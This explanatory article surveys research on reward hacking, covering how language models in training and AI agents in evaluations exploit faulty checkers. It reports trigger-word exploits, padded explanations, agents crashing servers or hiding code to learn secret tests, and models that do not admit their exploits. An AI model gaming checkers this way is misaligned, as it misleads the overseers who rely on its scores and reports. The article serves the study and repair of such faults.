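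The study included 36 main training runs with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six and was the most frequent in only two.

Exposure also predicted the timing. The exploited patterns had each collected between 234 and 804 accepted responses beforehand, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps. Six later runs were a harder test, because each starting model had learned only two of the patterns, from 3% to 3.8% of its examples, and the two factors predicted different patterns. The researchers recorded their predictions in advance. In all six runs, exposure predicted the right pattern, and the event fell within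 the predicted time window. In four more runs, a rule rejected one of the patterns outright, and the prediction for the remaining patterns was right in three.

Exposure describes the starting model, so it doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit becomes common. In the run with the lone "{", the model began to exploit "Thought process:" ten steps later and had switched to it by the end. On average, a pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. At first, most of those other responses were failed attempts at hard problems. Once "{" filled most of the group, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, and a pattern accepted 86% of the time could replace "{".

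All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In the 12 matched runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no exploit took hold. The advantage formula explains much of this difference. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had a typical advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. One judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, which is no better than the rate for ordinary responses to easy problems, so producing it there gave little advantage. The comparison is imperfect because the hard and easy problems also differed in their mix of sources.

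A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues included both the original version of a small judge and a version that Huang and colleagues had trained further. The extra training had raised the judge's accuracy on the model's own answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the model exploited the trained version in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one in three for the original. The trained version accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%.

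The experiment has two main limits. It used a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps, and a larger model might find exploits outside the 14 known kinds. Because the exploits were deliberately seeded, the experiment shows which one becomes dominant when several are available, but not how often a model would find one unaided. No exploitation occurred in three unseeded control runs against the most vulnerable judge. At the rate the model initially produced these patterns without seeding, it would have needed at least 7,800 steps to collect 234 accepted examples, even if the judge had accepted every one, though training could shorten that by making the patterns more common.

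### Random errors and errors with a trigger

A builder who knows only a checker's error rates can't calculate exposure, because the rates don't show which responses cause the errors. If the errors are random, this matters little. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong one earns an average equal to the rate of accepted errors. The difference between them is

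1 − accepted-error rate − false-rejection rate

With both error rates at 5%, correct answers earn 0.90 more than wrong ones on average, and with both at 20% they earn 0.60 more. Subtracting the group mean removes anything that right and wrong answers have in common, so only this difference guides training. Random errors shrink the difference and slow learning. If the two rates add up to 100%, the model learns nothing about correctness, and above 100% training favours wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that the scaling is exact only without the division by the standard deviation.

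Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random checker errors with errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which are easy to check exactly, using a checker with deliberately added faults. Each row of the table shows a separately trained model, tested on 500 new sums with the exact checker.

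| Checker used in training | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
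| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two trigger words led to different results because they affected the rest of the answer differently. With "Certainly", a model opened with the word and then worked through the sum much as before. Soon nearly every response passed, so the groups had no differences left for the model to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", a model wrote something that looked like a Python program and then made up the program's output. Training rewarded this habit until the model could hardly do the sums.

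To measure the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage with the exact checker and average it over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that those responses tend to be better than the rest of their groups. The team then trained OLMo3-7B against about 60 checkers, each of which accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

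| Phrase that guarantees a pass | Share of initial responses | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases occur naturally in correct working, so the model used them more and more, and its accuracy levelled off. The last is part of the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign as "reason step by" but half as common, and the model stopped using it before it became frequent.

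This fits the idea of exposure, since each phrase was certain to pass and the outcome depended partly on how often the model wrote it. In a run that started from a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the fault that had ruined the other models had no effect because the model never wrote "python" during training.

Reducing a trigger's acceptance rate can also make it harmless. When "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word and learned almost as well as with an exact checker. This is probably because a trigger that passes half the time beats an honest attempt only while the model gets most sums wrong.

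A checker with a lower error rate can also produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted nearly correct answers and restricted its tolerance to one side, so that it accepted, for example, answers that were slightly too high but not those slightly too low. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers than the original, but the models trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B. The one-sided tolerance presumably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

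False rejections did much less harm, even when they were extreme. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first were nearly all the correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo learned to repeat English words, which confused the language detector. But if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't get around it, and training on that subject can't teach the model anything.

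With the milder faults, using an exact checker for one training step in ten was mostly enough to keep accuracy from levelling off early. With the trigger "python", the models still collapsed unless the exact checker was used for every second step. Even then, they usually kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

The results held up with different random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But the faults were artificial, and a single word that guarantees a pass is unusually easy to exploit. Natural faults can be just as damaging when a model can produce outputs that exploit them. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:", and an experiment by Li and colleagues in which five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

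### An experiment with an exactly computable true reward

The exact checker for arithmetic scores only the final answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can also score the reasons for an answer exactly. Access rules determine whether to allow or block a software agent's action, based on ten features such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. The model receives the rules, the case and the decision, and has to explain which features led to the decision.

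There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can check them all. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is a minimal reason if no feature can be dropped without making it insufficient. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason) and recall (the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

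The team then trained Qwen3-4B against several faulty versions of this checker, while recording the true reward of every explanation. One version tested only whether the cited features were sufficient, which a model can satisfy by citing almost everything. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and the faulty checker gave it full marks. Its true precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55.

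Over 150 steps of training with this faulty checker, the checker's score on new cases rose to 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. That fall is modest, given a sampling error of about 0.02 on each figure. The difference from two models trained on the true reward is clearer, since they reached 0.838 and 0.905.

Arunkumar and colleagues also measured each checker's selection error, which doesn't require a trained model. They took pairs of explanations with different true rewards and counted how often the checker scored the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. This is the chance that best-of-two selection would pick the worse explanation. It also matters for group-relative training, which depends on how responses rank against each other, so a checker that marks every explanation 0.2 too low does no harm. The next table gives the results for the main types of checker.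 The team first measured selection error before training, but the table uses a second measurement, made after these runs and on the kind of cases used in training. Where the table gives two figures for the true reward, they come from different random seeds.

| Checker used in training | Selection error | True reward after training (0.731 before) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | – |
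| Tests only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.193 | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | 0.714 | Starved |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | Harmless |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | Harmless |

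In the hacked runs, the models learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant features, which neither checker penalised. In the starved run, the model nearly always stated the decision correctly, so all eight explanations in a group passed, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. In the diluted runs, random misreadings obscured the differences between good and bad explanations, and the models ended up slightly worse than they began. The harmless checkers often misjudged how good the explanations were but mostly ranked them correctly.

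Selection error alone doesn't explain the results in the table. The checker without a precision term and the one with random misreadings had almost the same selection error and did similar damage, but the first produced updates in only half as many steps. The researchers therefore multiplied selection error by the share of steps with an update, and compared the product with the loss of true reward relative to exact training. Checkers that scored explanations too high on average did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of this product as those that scored them too low. The researchers explain that scoring too high rewards some bad behaviour that the model can learn, whereas scoring too low mostly wastes good examples.

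The team fitted this formula after the runs had finished, so they repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, and for some runs a different model. They recorded most of their predictions beforehand. All ten new runs with the sufficiency checker ended below their exact-reward controls, seven of them by more than two standard errors, and all ten produced padded explanations. Generous checkers again did more damage per unit than harsh ones, although the ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5.

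The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency checker had caused average damage of 0.218 in the original runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The team tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and the length of training, and none accounted for the difference. Of the 16 predictions they could score, nine held, six failed and one held only within the margin of error. One prediction that held was that a more competent starting model would be easier to hack. With better initial training, the damage to one model rose from 0.017 to 0.087.

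The measure of selection error is therefore more useful for ranking checkers than for predicting how much harm each will do. It also requires pairs of outputs whose true quality is known, and few tasks have an exact way to determine that quality. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and the task was narrow. In training on 14 real access policies, the model already did so well that there were too few updates to show any clear damage.

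The padding did, however, carry over to real policies the hacked model had never seen. The model cited almost every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965, and had the highest combined score of the six models compared, although the differences in that score were within the margin of error. The true measure penalised the padding little, because citing nearly everything on these policies lowered precision only slightly.

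### Are noisy checkers good enough?

Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate many checker errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and rewarded it for the share of unit tests each program passed. Their main experiment used a fixed probability of reversing every test result for an entire group of programs, with a new random draw each time a prompt came up.

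With up to 20% of groups reversed, the trained models scored within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% achieved with correct rewards. At 30% they lost about 2 points, and at 40% the loss was substantial. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and the uncertainty is larger than some of these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error, for a reason that follows from the advantage formula. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group and leaves the sizes alone. If the probability of a reversal is p, the average advantage is

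(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the correct advantage. At p = 20%, training still pushes in the right direction on average, with 60% of its normal strength. If all eight programs in a group fail every test, reversing the results makes them all pass, and the group still has no effect.

Errors that affect individual responses are worse than errors that affect whole groups. If each of eight failing programs independently has a 10% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes is 57%. If exactly one passes, it gets the full advantage of 2.47. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the results of 10% of individual programs lowered the model's best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing the results of 10% of groups lowered it only to 89.1%. They ran each setting only a few times.

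Gupta and Joshi's survey shows how much tolerance for wrong rewards varies. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered one model's final accuracy on competition mathematics only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Training settings matter too. When Arunkumar and colleagues used a checker with 15% misreadings, the true reward was 0.678 in their final set-up but fell to 0.083 in an earlier one, which had no limit on the size of updates and differed in other ways. One run with the exact checker also did badly in the earlier set-up, so the misreadings weren't the only cause.

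The same error percentage can mean different amounts of error in different studies. When a checker misreads each of ten features 15% of the time, it misreads at least one of them in 80% of explanations. A 15% rate in that experiment therefore corrupts far more rewards than reversing 15% of groups.

The two sides of the dispute studied different errors. The main experiments by Plesner and colleagues and by Lv and colleagues used random errors that didn't depend on what the model wrote, so the model couldn't make them more frequent by changing its responses. Egashira and colleagues' trigger words, Lyu and colleagues' empty answers and the padded explanations all caused errors that became more common as the model learned. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge this distinction and state that their controlled experiments don't cover a checker's persistent blind spots.

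Plesner and colleagues also tried two language models as checkers, which can have such blind spots. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion, its score peaked early at 70.4% and then fell, while the judge's own scores kept rising. This looks like exploitation, but there was only one run with each judge, and they did not identify what the model was doing to raise the judge's scores.

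A persistent error isn't always harmful, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training on test suites with natural gaps against training on more complete ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gaps raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged. Wrong reference answers are persistent too, but each affects only its own question, so a model can't learn a habit that carries the error over to other questions. Zhu and Kang trained a model entirely on wrong answers that it had produced itself, and it scored 9 points lower on competition mathematics than when trained on correct ones. That loss was much smaller than the collapse that "python" caused.

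An imperfect checker is therefore good enough when its errors are random and not too frequent, or when the model rarely triggers its faults. A builder can't tell whether a checker meets either condition from its error rate alone or from its verdicts during training. Sampling responses from the starting model gives better evidence. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses for each starting model and difficulty level, about 5% of what a single training run generates, and found every pattern that later became dominant in training. A sample of that size could still miss a much rarer exploit that a longer run would find.

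## Finding an exploit and repairing the rule

If an exploit is too rare to appear in a sample taken before training, the builder will see it only after the search has made it common. By then there are usually signs of it. The checker's score may keep rising while other measures of quality stall, the outputs may suddenly look alike, or outputs that passed may fail when someone restates the task in an equivalent form. Each of these signs can also have a harmless cause, so the builder has to investigate.

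### A score that outruns an independent measure

The most direct test is to score the same outputs with a second method that training never uses. Huang and colleagues did this while training a model on mathematics. At each checkpoint, they had the model answer 1,000 questions drawn from the training set and compared the checker's rewards with GPT-4o's marks. When the checker was a small judge that they had trained further, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's marks after about 450 training iterations. The two scores stayed close when the checker was the judge's original version or a rule-based one.

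Moya and colleagues designed a task in which the rate of accepted errors can be calculated from two scores. A table replaces each of the digits 1 and 2 with a pair of digits, and the model applies it to a string of six digits. A correct answer has all six pairs right, but the checker tests only the last pair. Every correct answer therefore passes, so the share of accepted errors is the share of answers that pass minus the share that are correct. If 90% pass and 60% are correct, 30% are accepted errors.

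Most checkers also reject some good outputs, so the gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy understates how many bad outputs they accept. If 35% of all answers were wrong but accepted and 5% were correct but rejected, the same model would still have 90% of its answers accepted and 60% correct. A builder should therefore count both kinds of error as well as compare the averages.

Applying both scores to the same outputs also measures the gap between them more precisely. Suppose 2% of 1,000 responses are accepted errors and there are no false rejections. The measured gap is then 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the builder instead scored two separate samples of 1,000, with about half of each passing, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and a 2-point gap could easily be chance.

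A second measure can have the same faults as the first. GPT-4o itself, for example, accepted some of Zhao and colleagues' empty responses. Two model judges may therefore agree because both accept the same exploit. If they disagree, the second judge may be wrong, for instance because a stronger model has begun to write correct answers in forms that the judge can't handle. Someone has to read a sample of the disputed outputs to find out which judge is wrong.

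### Outputs that become alike

An exploit that works on many tasks tends to make the outputs for those tasks similar. In the run that ended with almost nothing but "Thought Process:", counting the most common opening would have exposed the exploit. A builder can also track the length of the outputs and how many different outputs the generator writes for the same prompt.

But outputs can also be similar for a harmless reason, such as when a model has learned to put its answers in the box its checker requires. One way to tell the difference is to add the shared feature to outputs that are known to be wrong. A shared opening phrase is an exploit if adding it makes a wrong answer pass, while the box is only formatting if a wrong answer inside it still fails.

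An exploit is already common by the time outputs look alike. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to detect exploits earlier. The team generated 1,200 programming problems, each with a checker vulnerable to one of 26 kinds of exploit. They also ran every solution through a secure checker, and counted a program as an exploit if it passed the vulnerable checker but failed the secure one. They then fine-tuned a language model, GPT-OSS-20b, on examples of some kinds of exploit and watched for the other kinds.

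| Checkpoint | Exploits as a share of attempts | Exploits whose reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 75% (of 4) |
| 15 | 0.45% | 62.5% (of 56) |
| 44 | 6.6% | 16.7% (of 192) |

EleutherAI describes the early exploits as seemingly accidental, because the model reasoned in an ordinary way and happened to write a program that fooled the checker. A monitor that searches a model's written reasoning for signs of intent would therefore miss many exploits while they are still rare.

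The team also tried to forecast which kinds of exploit would become common. They started the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to exploits, then measured how likely the model was to write that text itself and how often an exploit followed. They used these two numbers to estimate how often the model would exploit spontaneously. The early estimates were hundreds to 100,000 times too low, but their trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases that later passed a 10% exploit rate from the ten that didn't. EleutherAI cautions that this was an easy test, because it mostly distinguished a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. Exposure, the forecast that Lyu and colleagues used, has been tested more realistically, but it requires a list of patterns to watch for.

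A builder can test whether an agent will use a loophole by planting one. Roth and colleagues did this in text games, with loopholes such as a hidden file containing the solution. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) later applied the idea to tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The software around the task records whether the agent reads the file, so nobody has to interpret its behaviour afterwards. An agent that ignores a planted loophole may still find a fault that the builder doesn't know about.

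### Restating the task

To find an exploit, a builder can keep the output fixed and change the task in a way that shouldn't matter. This reverses the method software testers use when they test a checker by rewriting outputs for the same task.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied this to logic puzzles about trains. A model receives a description of several trains and their cars, along with each train's direction, east or west, and has to write a short rule that explains the directions. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule would be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The usual checker only tests whether a rule gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so it also accepts an answer that lists the directions, such as "train0 goes east".

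The restatement test renames the trains and cars but leaves their colours and other attributes unchanged. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose internal workings and full reasoning are hidden.

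The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The table gives results for some of the models. A puzzle counts as solved only if the rule still holds after the renaming.

| Model | Solved, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
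| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary checker would have ranked these models very differently. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% and GPT-5 about 50%. More than 90% of shortcuts came from the harder half of the benchmark, where finding a real rule takes the most work. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts but also many more real solutions.

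Some of the lists looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one particular car, or another particular car, and so on through the list. Helff and colleagues suggest that training pressure may encourage models to disguise lists this way. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so GPT-5 put its list in that form.

The paper attributes shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because all eight models believed to lack such training produced none. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and because three of the eight, from the Ministral family, wrote valid logic only about half the time and so had fewer chances to pass, with or without a shortcut. Both OLMo-3 models had this kind of training but also produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more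 of it, produced 13.

Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming check. In the run with the ordinary checker, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. Training with the ordinary checker can evidently lead a model to take shortcuts, at least on these puzzles and at this size.

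A restatement exposes only the exploits that depend on what it changes. For example, an answer that described each eastbound train by its complete set of colours and shapes, without using names, would pass the renamed puzzle but be little better than a list. The builder could catch it by testing the rule on new trains that follow the same pattern. A program that prints "Mr Feynman" likewise fails once someone changes the name in its test.

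### Cheating in evaluations of AI agents

Evaluations also have output rules, and an agent that can run software and search the internet has many ways to satisfy them. Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how its designers implemented it. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the model finds information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing what the task intended.

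CAISI searched its past evaluation records for both. It published the share of records in which cheating led to a successful result.

| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote a patch that only satisfied the tests, for example by disabling a check | 0.2% |
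| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on vulnerable servers) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Averages like these can hide large differences between models and between tasks. According to CAISI, all the test-only patches came from o4-mini, which wrote them for 5 of 498 tasks. That is 1% of its attempts, five times the figure in the table, which covers five models. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that exploits a known flaw. Instead, it sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding, which was all the scoring system checked for.

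The figures are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several language models read each record alongside the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, then rated their confidence that it showed cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, after people had checked the successful ones. CAISI had collected the records for different purposes, with different models on different benchmarks.

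Models attempted exploits much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, every model tried to guess the secret answer at least once, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original test files before grading.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to cheat, so its figures aren't comparable with CAISI's, which count only successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for this behaviour sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, for instance by attacking a system outside the permitted scope. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, and concludes that the details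 of a model's training have a large influence.

When asked, the models often failed to acknowledge an attempted exploit, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore relies on people and a monitoring model to read the records of what each agent did.

Cheating can make a measurement useless, as happened when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests.

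| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting these attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

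METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. It judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. No calculation could have shown whether the model could have done the work without cheating, because the records only show how it cheated.

### Why a ban may only move the search

Repairing a rule by banning the exploit tends to fail, according to an argument that AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. If a search selected an output because it scored well, similar outputs probably score well too. After a ban, the search will move to the most similar output that the ban doesn't cover.

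Suppose an exploit scores 100, forty variants of it score between 90 and 99, and the best honest output scores 85. If the builder bans only the first exploit, the search will return one of the variants. It will return the honest output only after the rule excludes all 41.

The synthesiser that took the "r" of "Mr" from "Richard" is a small real case, because its designers had already banned constant strings.

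The argument depends on three conditions:

1. The system is searching for whatever meets a criterion, so blocking one solution leaves the reason for choosing it in place.
2. The space of possible outputs is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every close relative of the banned one.
3. The system has no exact definition of what its designers want, only a rule that approximates it.

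A list of bans can be complete if the second condition doesn't hold. In noughts and crosses, a designer who wants a program to avoid the centre square can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Pu and colleagues' row of four cells is also small enough to check completely.

Chess shows why the third condition matters. There are far too many possible games to list, but the rules define checkmate exactly, so a strong chess program doesn't need a growing list of banned moves to keep it playing for a win. If a weak program keeps giving away its queen on the right side of the board and someone forbids that, it may well start giving it away on the left.

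The argument also fails when the remaining exploits are harder to reach than an honest solution. If the forty variants scored below 85, a single ban would be enough. In training, exposure predicts a model's next exploit better than similarity does. The next exploit is often a variant of the banned one because the model already writes something close to it, but a completely different pattern can be more common or pass more often.

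Critics object that the usual examples involve unrealistically narrow bans. In one, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, its owner bans breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. Any sensible owner, the critics say, would ban breaking things. Their objection is sound where the builder can state the general requirement and a checker can apply it. The argument these examples illustrate is strongest where the builder can recognise each bad output but can't define what the bad outputs have in common.

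### Eurisko's fleets

A naval war game provided an early example of a ban that led to new exploits. Lenat's *EURISKO* describes a program he built to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. He gave it the rules of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players design fleets and fight with them. Eurisko simulated a battle, analysed the result, adjusted the fleets and tried again, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*.

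Lenat entered the resulting fleet in the game's US championship in 1981. Most other players brought about 20 agile ships, each with one huge weapon. Eurisko's fleet had a large number of almost stationary ships with many small weapons, and it won.

Part of its strength came from an odd use of fuel tenders, the support ships that every fleet had to keep away from the battle. The rules required a minimum tonnage of tenders but didn't restrict the type of ship, so Eurisko used warships. When a ship at the front was damaged, it changed places with an undamaged one at the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, although other players had done it only in desperation near the end of a battle.

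The organisers changed the rules so that ships could no longer change places instantly. According to a wiki entry on Eurisko edited by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the changes for the second tournament came only a week before it began. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole allowed a damaged ship to sink itself to avoid slowing down the rest of the fleet. Eurisko won again in 1982 with much the same strategy.

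All three conditions were present. Eurisko searched for whatever won battles, the space of possible fleets was enormous, and the organisers had no exact definition of the kind of contest they wanted. But it isn't clear how much of the searching the program did. Lenat checked its work each morning and removed heuristics that looked unpromising. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* includes the argument that Lenat was probably the real winner and used Eurisko for calculations that would have been tedious by hand. The lesson about the rules is the same in either case, because people can search for loopholes too.

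### General checks

The organisers banned particular manoeuvres. A more general repair removes something that many related exploits depend on. SWE-bench restores its test files before grading, so an agent gains nothing by editing them to delete a test, change the expected result or suppress an error, and nobody has to recognise these tricks. Cutting off internet access would likewise prevent an agent from finding solutions online, however it worded its search.

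When the exploit is in the output itself, the builder can describe acceptable outputs. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports such a repair. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps, for example to send messages or arrange meetings. Its checker takes each agent action that changes something and compares it with the corresponding action in a reference solution. It uses exact matching for details such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model to judge free text.

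When the team trained an agent against this checker, the agent found an exploit in tasks that required only an answer to a question. It filled its message to the user with long strings that resembled program code, with many nested conditions but no useful information. The strings grew more complicated as training went on, and they overwhelmed the judge, which accepted them as correct answers.

Froger and colleagues had the judge check the style of every message, regardless of the task. Banning the particular symbols in these messages would not have been enough, because a model can write meaningless code in many notations. In their follow-up experiments, the style check stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. They give no figures for these runs, so it is hard to tell how much training the repaired judge withstood.

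A style check of this kind resembles an allowed list, and it will reject good outputs that don't fit the expected style. Phone assistant users rarely want a message full of code, so the check probably rejected few good outputs in Gaia2. It would be a poor choice for a programming assistant.

After a repair, a builder needs to test the checker again for both kinds of error. Froger and colleagues altered reference solutions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, and confirmed that the checker responded correctly. They note that such tests catch only the behaviour someone has anticipated. They also compared the checker with human labels on 450 records of agents at work. Its precision was 99% and its recall 95%, compared with 53% and 83% for a language model that judged the whole record in one go. Those records came from agents running on various models, so the comparison may be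 of little use for predicting which exploits an agent would find with further training.

Helff and colleagues' renaming check is also a general repair. It rejects every answer that relies on the trains' names, whatever form the answer takes, and it rejects no good answers because a real rule never depends on the names.

### Retraining a checker on what fooled it

If the checker is a trained model, the builder can add the exploits to its training data with the correct labels. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this thoroughly in 2021 and 2022. The task was to continue a story by one sentence without describing an injury to anyone. A language model wrote the sentences, and a classifier with about 300 million parameters rejected any that seemed to include an injury.

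Redwood set the classifier to be very cautious, and it rejected more than half of all proposed sentences. Readers hardly noticed a loss of quality, preferring unfiltered sentences only about 51% of the time. Even before any special training, the classifier let through an injury in only about one in 33,000 cases. Labelling enough random samples to find a single failure would have cost about $10,000.

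Contractors who deliberately looked for failures did much better. They had tools that helped them rewrite a passage until the classifier accepted it, and they found a failure every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8. Redwood added several thousand such examples to the training data and repeated the process over several rounds.

Contractors could still fool the retrained classifier, but it took them 26 minutes per example, twice as long as before. The retrained classifier resisted most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, and those versions failed on most of the examples aimed at later ones. So the retraining fixed many faults without creating an equal number of new ones. On ordinary stories, the failure rate fell from 0.003% to 0.002%, or from about three failures to two in Redwood's 100,000 test examples.

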